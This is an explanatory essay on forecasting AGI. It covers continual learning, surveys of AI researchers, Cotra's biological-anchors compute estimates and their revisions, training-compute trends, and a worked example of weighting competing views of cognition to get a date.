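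Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Their contest results don't show how well either will do at other work.

#### Is the comparison with people fair?

On Patel's podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied to the point about data. A model starts with random weights, while evolution has shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so he thinks pretraining stands in for part of evolution as well as part of childhood. On this view, the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model, which can pick up a new format or rule from a few examples in its instructions.

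Sutskever had already argued that the brain must have a better way of learning. Evolution may explain why people learn so quickly to see and walk, but they also learn algebra and computer programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. This is a serious argument, though an adult who takes up programming has already spent years on language and logic. It has also lost some force since GPT-6 Astra did so well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has yet shown an AI learning to drive a car or manage a client that quickly.

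#### Can notes and retraining do the job?

Companies can substitute for continual learning by giving the model a long context (the text it can take into account at once), letting it write notes for itself, or retraining it often.

Since 2024, some models have had contexts of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An AI doing the work of an accountant who reads and writes 15,000 words a day would fill that in 50 working days, or ten weeks, and then have to start leaving things out. If it kept notes 2% as long as the original material, the same context would cover 2,500 working days, or about ten years.

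Whether this works depends on what the notes leave out. A note can easily record that a client always sends the March invoices late, but the tone that calms a particular client is harder to describe, and so is an experienced auditor's sense that a set of accounts looks wrong. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 had to last for only one game, not months of work.

Programming is the best example of success without continual learning. In the same February interview, Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code records most of what earlier workers decided, while few other jobs leave such a complete record. Amodei answered that general training and long contexts might be enough for most of the economic value, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. Karpathy had also become much more optimistic about programming in four months. He wrote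 in February that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. The weights of those agents were still not updated by learning from their users.

Retraining changes the weights, which is closer to what people do. Its main problem is forgetting, because the changes that store a new fact can damage old facts. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025) by teaching a model new facts and retesting it on general questions it could already answer. After ordinary retraining, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of its memory most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

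Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tried a different remedy in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026). They showed a model a worked example, which improved its answers, and then trained it to give similar answers without the example. Because the model was learning from answers in its own style, it forgot much less than with ordinary retraining. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

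Neither experiment comes close to six months in an office, where nobody picks out which of the day's events are worth learning. But forgetting now looks like an engineering problem on which researchers are making progress. Some firms can also manage without a general solution, as Unilever did when it tuned its own models to process trade claims. Such tuning is a slow, organized version of learning on the job. It suits a procedure repeated across thousands of cases much better than it suits a small firm with 40 very different clients.

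Most tests of AI at work can't settle the matter because they last a day or less. A better test would put an AI and a new employee in the same job for six months, let both keep notes, and compare how much each improved. If the AI started ahead and stayed ahead, an employer might not care that it had learned less.

### What do AI researchers believe?

The best-known evidence of expert opinion is a survey AAAI published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were mainly academics, and 19% worked in corporate research. Roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% figure is probably based on answers from far fewer than 475 people.

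The researchers on AAAI's panel gave reasons much like Patel's and Karpathy's. According to The Decoder, they said current systems cannot learn continuously, lack a structured memory of particular events, and are weak at long-term planning and reasoning about causes.

Some of the respondents' other answers now look wrong. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules of logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. But the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 were language models. They used symbolic software to check their proofs, but the ideas came from neural networks. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, AI experts have no track record in predicting AGI, so knowing the field well doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

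The 76% also depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing. A respondent who had pretraining in mind could say that events have confirmed the answer, because much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) instead groups reinforcement learning with pretraining, longer thinking and better software around the model as four sources of progress. He predicted in 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and he finds that they have so far. He and the respondent could therefore agree about what happened and still disagree about whether scaling was enough.

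Newer evidence of opinion doesn't repeat AAAI's question. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI100, a Stanford study of the field that concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. The same month, OpenAI published figures showing its pretraining improving faster than before. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests they take its progress seriously, but someone can want to slow AI down without believing that current methods lead to AGI.

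| Claim | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible, at least by learning from data | Van Rooij and colleagues; Landgrebe and Smith | AI that does nearly all human cognitive work |
| It needs a new idea | LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever | The missing ability improves steadily with no change of method |
| It needs more of the same | Amodei, for most of the economic value | One kind of failure persists through several generations of models while other scores rise |

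Patel and Karpathy fall between the last two rows, since both expect ordinary research to close the gap over several years. The line between those rows also moves over time. Training models to reason at length was a new idea in 2024, and by 2026 companies were scaling it up. If someone finds a good method of continual learning, companies will probably scale that up too, and people will still disagree about whether AGI needed a new idea.

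## How do views of human cognition change the expected date of AGI?

People who think of the brain as a computer can estimate a date for AGI from how much computing a brain does. If people's abilities come from computation that their brains learned to do, a machine with enough computing power and training should be able to learn them too. The date then depends on how much computing power and training the machine needs and how fast companies can provide them. Someone who thinks AI lacks an ability that nobody knows how to build can't estimate a date this way, because the date depends on a discovery.

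### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed attempt at such a calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", which she told the podcast AXRP (2021) means AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. That would be about 30% a year, three times Nadella's benchmark, so her target isn't the same as AGI. But the system she had in mind could do almost all the work that people do remotely, which would count as AGI under most definitions.

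To estimate the brain's computing power, she drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by her colleague Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate. He most trusted estimates of the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. He found 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second plausible and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

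Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. A lifetime of learning then takes

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range puts the lifetime figure anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26. Cotra doubted that a machine could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computing, because GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading and babies are born with some evolved abilities. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000.

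At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat evolution. Cotra estimated that animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at a typical moment, most of them about as intelligent as a tiny worm, and that together they performed 10^25 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

She gave the most weight to estimates between these extremes, which assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computing per second as the brain. Its training cost is

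F × H × N

where F is the computing the network does per second of experience, H is how many seconds it must act before it can learn whether it did well, and N is the number of such lessons it needs. H depends on what kind of thing cognition is. If running an accounting practice breaks down into short steps that a model can practice separately, H may be a few seconds or minutes. But if the important skill is learning a new job over many months, the model may have to practice whole months of learning, again and again. Going from one second to one year makes training 30 million times as expensive.

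Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have probably since trained larger models without publishing the figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the table extends that trend from Grok 4. Cotra's estimates assume the training methods of 2020, so the last column also assumes that better methods have cut the computing required by two-thirds every year since then.

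| What training must match | FLOP | Cotra's weight | Date with more computing only | Date with better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of brain activity | 10^24 | – | Passed | Passed |
| One lifetime, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% | End of 2025 | Passed |
| Brain-like network, lessons of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 2031 | 2027 |
| Brain-like network, lessons of months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 2041 | 2033 |
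| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | About 2046 | 2035 |

Cotra gave another 30% probability to needing a brain-like network trained on tasks that each last hours or days, and 10% to needing one with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave the last 10% to the possibility that even 10^41 operations would not be enough.

These dates are when a company would have enough computing power if the trends held, and the later ones are doubtful. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million now would cost about $920 billion in six years. In sixteen years it would cost thousands of times the world's annual output, so companies could reach the higher figures only with much better methods or much cheaper chips.

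Growth may also slow soon. About a third of it has come from training for longer, and Epoch AI expects companies to reach the longest worthwhile run, about nine months, around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top labs have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. At 2.5-fold growth and without better methods, getting from Grok 4 to 10^31 would take 11 years instead of six.

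### What follows from passing the lifetime figure?

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing as Cotra's lifetime estimate, and five times the top of the range based on Carlsmith's figures. On Epoch's trend, companies passed Cotra's estimate of 10^24 operations in about 2021 and did not get AGI. So the methods of that time could not turn a lifetime's worth of computing into an adult's abilities. The brain may learn more efficiently than those methods did, evolution may have supplied much of what a person would otherwise have to learn, or the brain may compute more than Carlsmith thought.

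Passing the figure also means that if somebody discovers how to make AI learn as efficiently as a child does, companies will already have enough computing power to use the discovery. A single H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and the largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. People who think AI is missing one important idea should therefore expect AGI fairly soon after somebody finds it. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that Cotra's method is useful for setting limits on the date rather than picking one.

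An old objection to such forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right software, which might be very hard to write. Carlsmith raises it against Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who based their forecasts on when computers would match the brain's computing power. Cotra's method partly addresses this objection, because training is how developers get software they couldn't write themselves. But the method works only if training can produce the missing abilities at some affordable scale. Cotra thought someone could defend a 25% chance that none of her estimates would be enough, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Yann LeCun might well defend 50%, given his doubts about scaling.

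Eliezer Yudkowsky objected for the opposite reason, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant and bring AI sooner. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made.

### Why did Cotra's dates move?

Cotra's 2020 report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised these estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

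She made that revision partly because she changed her mind about which mental abilities matter. In 2020 she thought a transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require very long lessons. By 2022 she thought AI could transform the world without that ability if it was good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and that it could help develop more efficient learning later. She had seen little evidence that efficient learning was getting easier to build.

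More recently, Cotra has said that AI will outperform the best people at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, an interview summary. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, that there was a 5% chance AI would outdo the leading expert in every field by the end of the year.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error in her 2020 forecast mainly to her estimate of how fast training methods would improve, which had nothing to do with the brain. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. She expected better methods and more computing together to produce 3.6-fold growth a year, but the real figure was 10.7-fold. If AI had to improve by a factor of 10^12 from its 2020 level, that would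 take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. With the corrected rates, an updated version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that a complicated forecast can depend on one or two rough guesses. Two people with the same theory of the brain could therefore still disagree by a decade about the date.

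### What date does each view imply?

Each of the main views about what AI is missing leads to a different kind of forecast.

| View | Work done on a computer | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition is learned computation that scaling can match | Within years | Later, as robots improve |
| One ability, such as continual learning, is missing | Soon after a discovery that nobody can date | Later still |
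| Much of cognition depends on a body | Early for most tasks | Late |
| Learning human cognition from data is intractable | Never by these methods | Never by these methods |
| Cognitive labor always moves on (Nadella) | A date for each of today's tasks, none for "all of it" | Not covered |

Forecasters who think scaling is enough revise their dates as new results come out. Three months after the previous forecast, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), another forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

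If AI still lacks one ability that AGI requires, new test scores are much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Suppose researchers have the same chance of finding that ability every year, starting now. At 5% a year, they have an even chance of finding it by about 2040. At 10%, they reach even odds in 2033, and at 20%, in early 2030. Nobody knows which rate is right, and AI's progress on other abilities won't reveal it. The rate could also rise as AI does more of the research.

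If much of cognition requires a body, the expected date of AGI depends mostly on whether AGI has to include physical work. Someone who holds this view could agree with Suleyman's prediction about lawyers in 2027 and still expect nurses to have jobs in 2060.

People who think AGI can't feasibly be built by learning from data give no date for that approach, but their view doesn't rule out every other method. Landgrebe and Smith would say that no machine will ever reach AGI.

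Nadella's view also leaves AGI without a date, because AI can never finish "all" cognitive work if people keep inventing more of it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks, for example to the office work people did in February 2025, when Nadella made the argument. AI could do all of those tasks by a particular date, and nothing he said suggests that it won't.

### How can somebody combine these views?

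Few people are certain of one view of human cognition, so a sensible forecast weights each view by how likely it is to be right. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both define AGI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work on a computer. They agree on how likely AGI is by the end of 2030 if each view is right, but disagree on how likely each view is to be right.

| View | Chance of AGI by 2030 if it is right | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
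|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| One ability is missing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Current methods can't get there | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Each person multiplies the chances by the weights and adds up the results:

Anna: 0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 44%

Ben: 0.3 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

Anna and Ben could have read the same papers and accepted every benchmark score in them. They disagree because the scores don't settle whether AI will learn to do what it still can't.

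The difference looks larger when they each give a single date. Suppose they also agree that the chances by 2040 are 95%, 70% and 0%. Anna's total for 2040 is then about 69% and Ben's just under 50%. Anna would say AGI is as likely as not by the early 2030s, while Ben would say by about 2040. A third person who gave more than half the weight to the view that current methods can't produce AGI might have no such date, even if the next model were very impressive.

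Anna and Ben should change their weights after a new result only if that result was more likely under some views than others. For example, an AI with no new learning method might work in an office for six months and improve as much as a new employee would. They might put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 60% if scaling is enough, 20% if an ability is missing and 5% if current methods can't produce AGI. If it happens, Anna's estimate for 2030 should rise to about 62% and Ben's to about 55%, which would halve the gap between them.

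### Which observations should change the weights?

| Observation | What it favors | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become far more useful with no new method | Scaling | Yes, in programming |
| AI proves famous conjectures that people couldn't | Scaling, over the view that current methods can't get there | Yes |
| AI learns an unfamiliar game as well as a person | Scaling | Yes for simple games, not for hard ones |
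| AI runs a long, messy project by itself | Scaling | Not for something like a wedding |
| AI improves over six months in a job as an employee would | Scaling, if no new method was needed | No |
| One weakness survives several generations of models | A missing ability | Partly; models still don't keep learning after release |
| Robots learn nursing or repairs from more data alone | Scaling, over dependence on a body | No |
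| Progress stalls although computing keeps growing | A missing ability, or intractability | No |

The improvement in programming agents is good evidence for scaling because several well-known people had predicted that agents would first need something new. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found no visible progress on continual learning or world models before agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. He credits more computing and reinforcement learning with making mistakes at each step rare enough for people to hand over whole tasks. But programming gives AI unusually quick and clear feedback, so the improvement should count for less as evidence about work where feedback is slow.

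Cotra's predictions for 2026 cover a wider range of tasks, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her expectations. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. She had also expected the best model to reach 169 on Epoch's index by the end of the year, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

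The results from games were more mixed. Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, perhaps not much slower than a ten-year-old. Cotra argues that Fable learned more efficiently than a child, measured by computation. By her rough figures, a child's brain would do as much computing in 50 hours as a leading model does in processing 450 million tokens. That comparison leaves out both the model's training and the child's evolution, and the internet is full of Pokémon guides that Fable may have trained on. For a harder test, she chose Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, and assumed that the AI had not trained on guides to it. In August, AI was still far from matching a top player with 50 hours of practice.

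Planning real events was harder still. Cotra wasn't sure whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, but she was confident that it had not organized a wedding for 100 guests, because she would have heard about it. A wedding involves months of dealing with caterers, relatives and changes of plan. If models learn to handle all that through more training alone, people who think the models lack some necessary ability should become much less confident in that view.

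If methods keep improving threefold a year and computing keeps growing fivefold, companies will reach the equivalent of Cotra's 10^31 FLOP in about 2027. Her estimate was uncertain by several powers of ten, so AI that falls short of AGI that year wouldn't refute the view that scaling is enough. But that view will be much less convincing if training runs reach a thousand times that amount and AI still can't look after an accountant's clients for a year.
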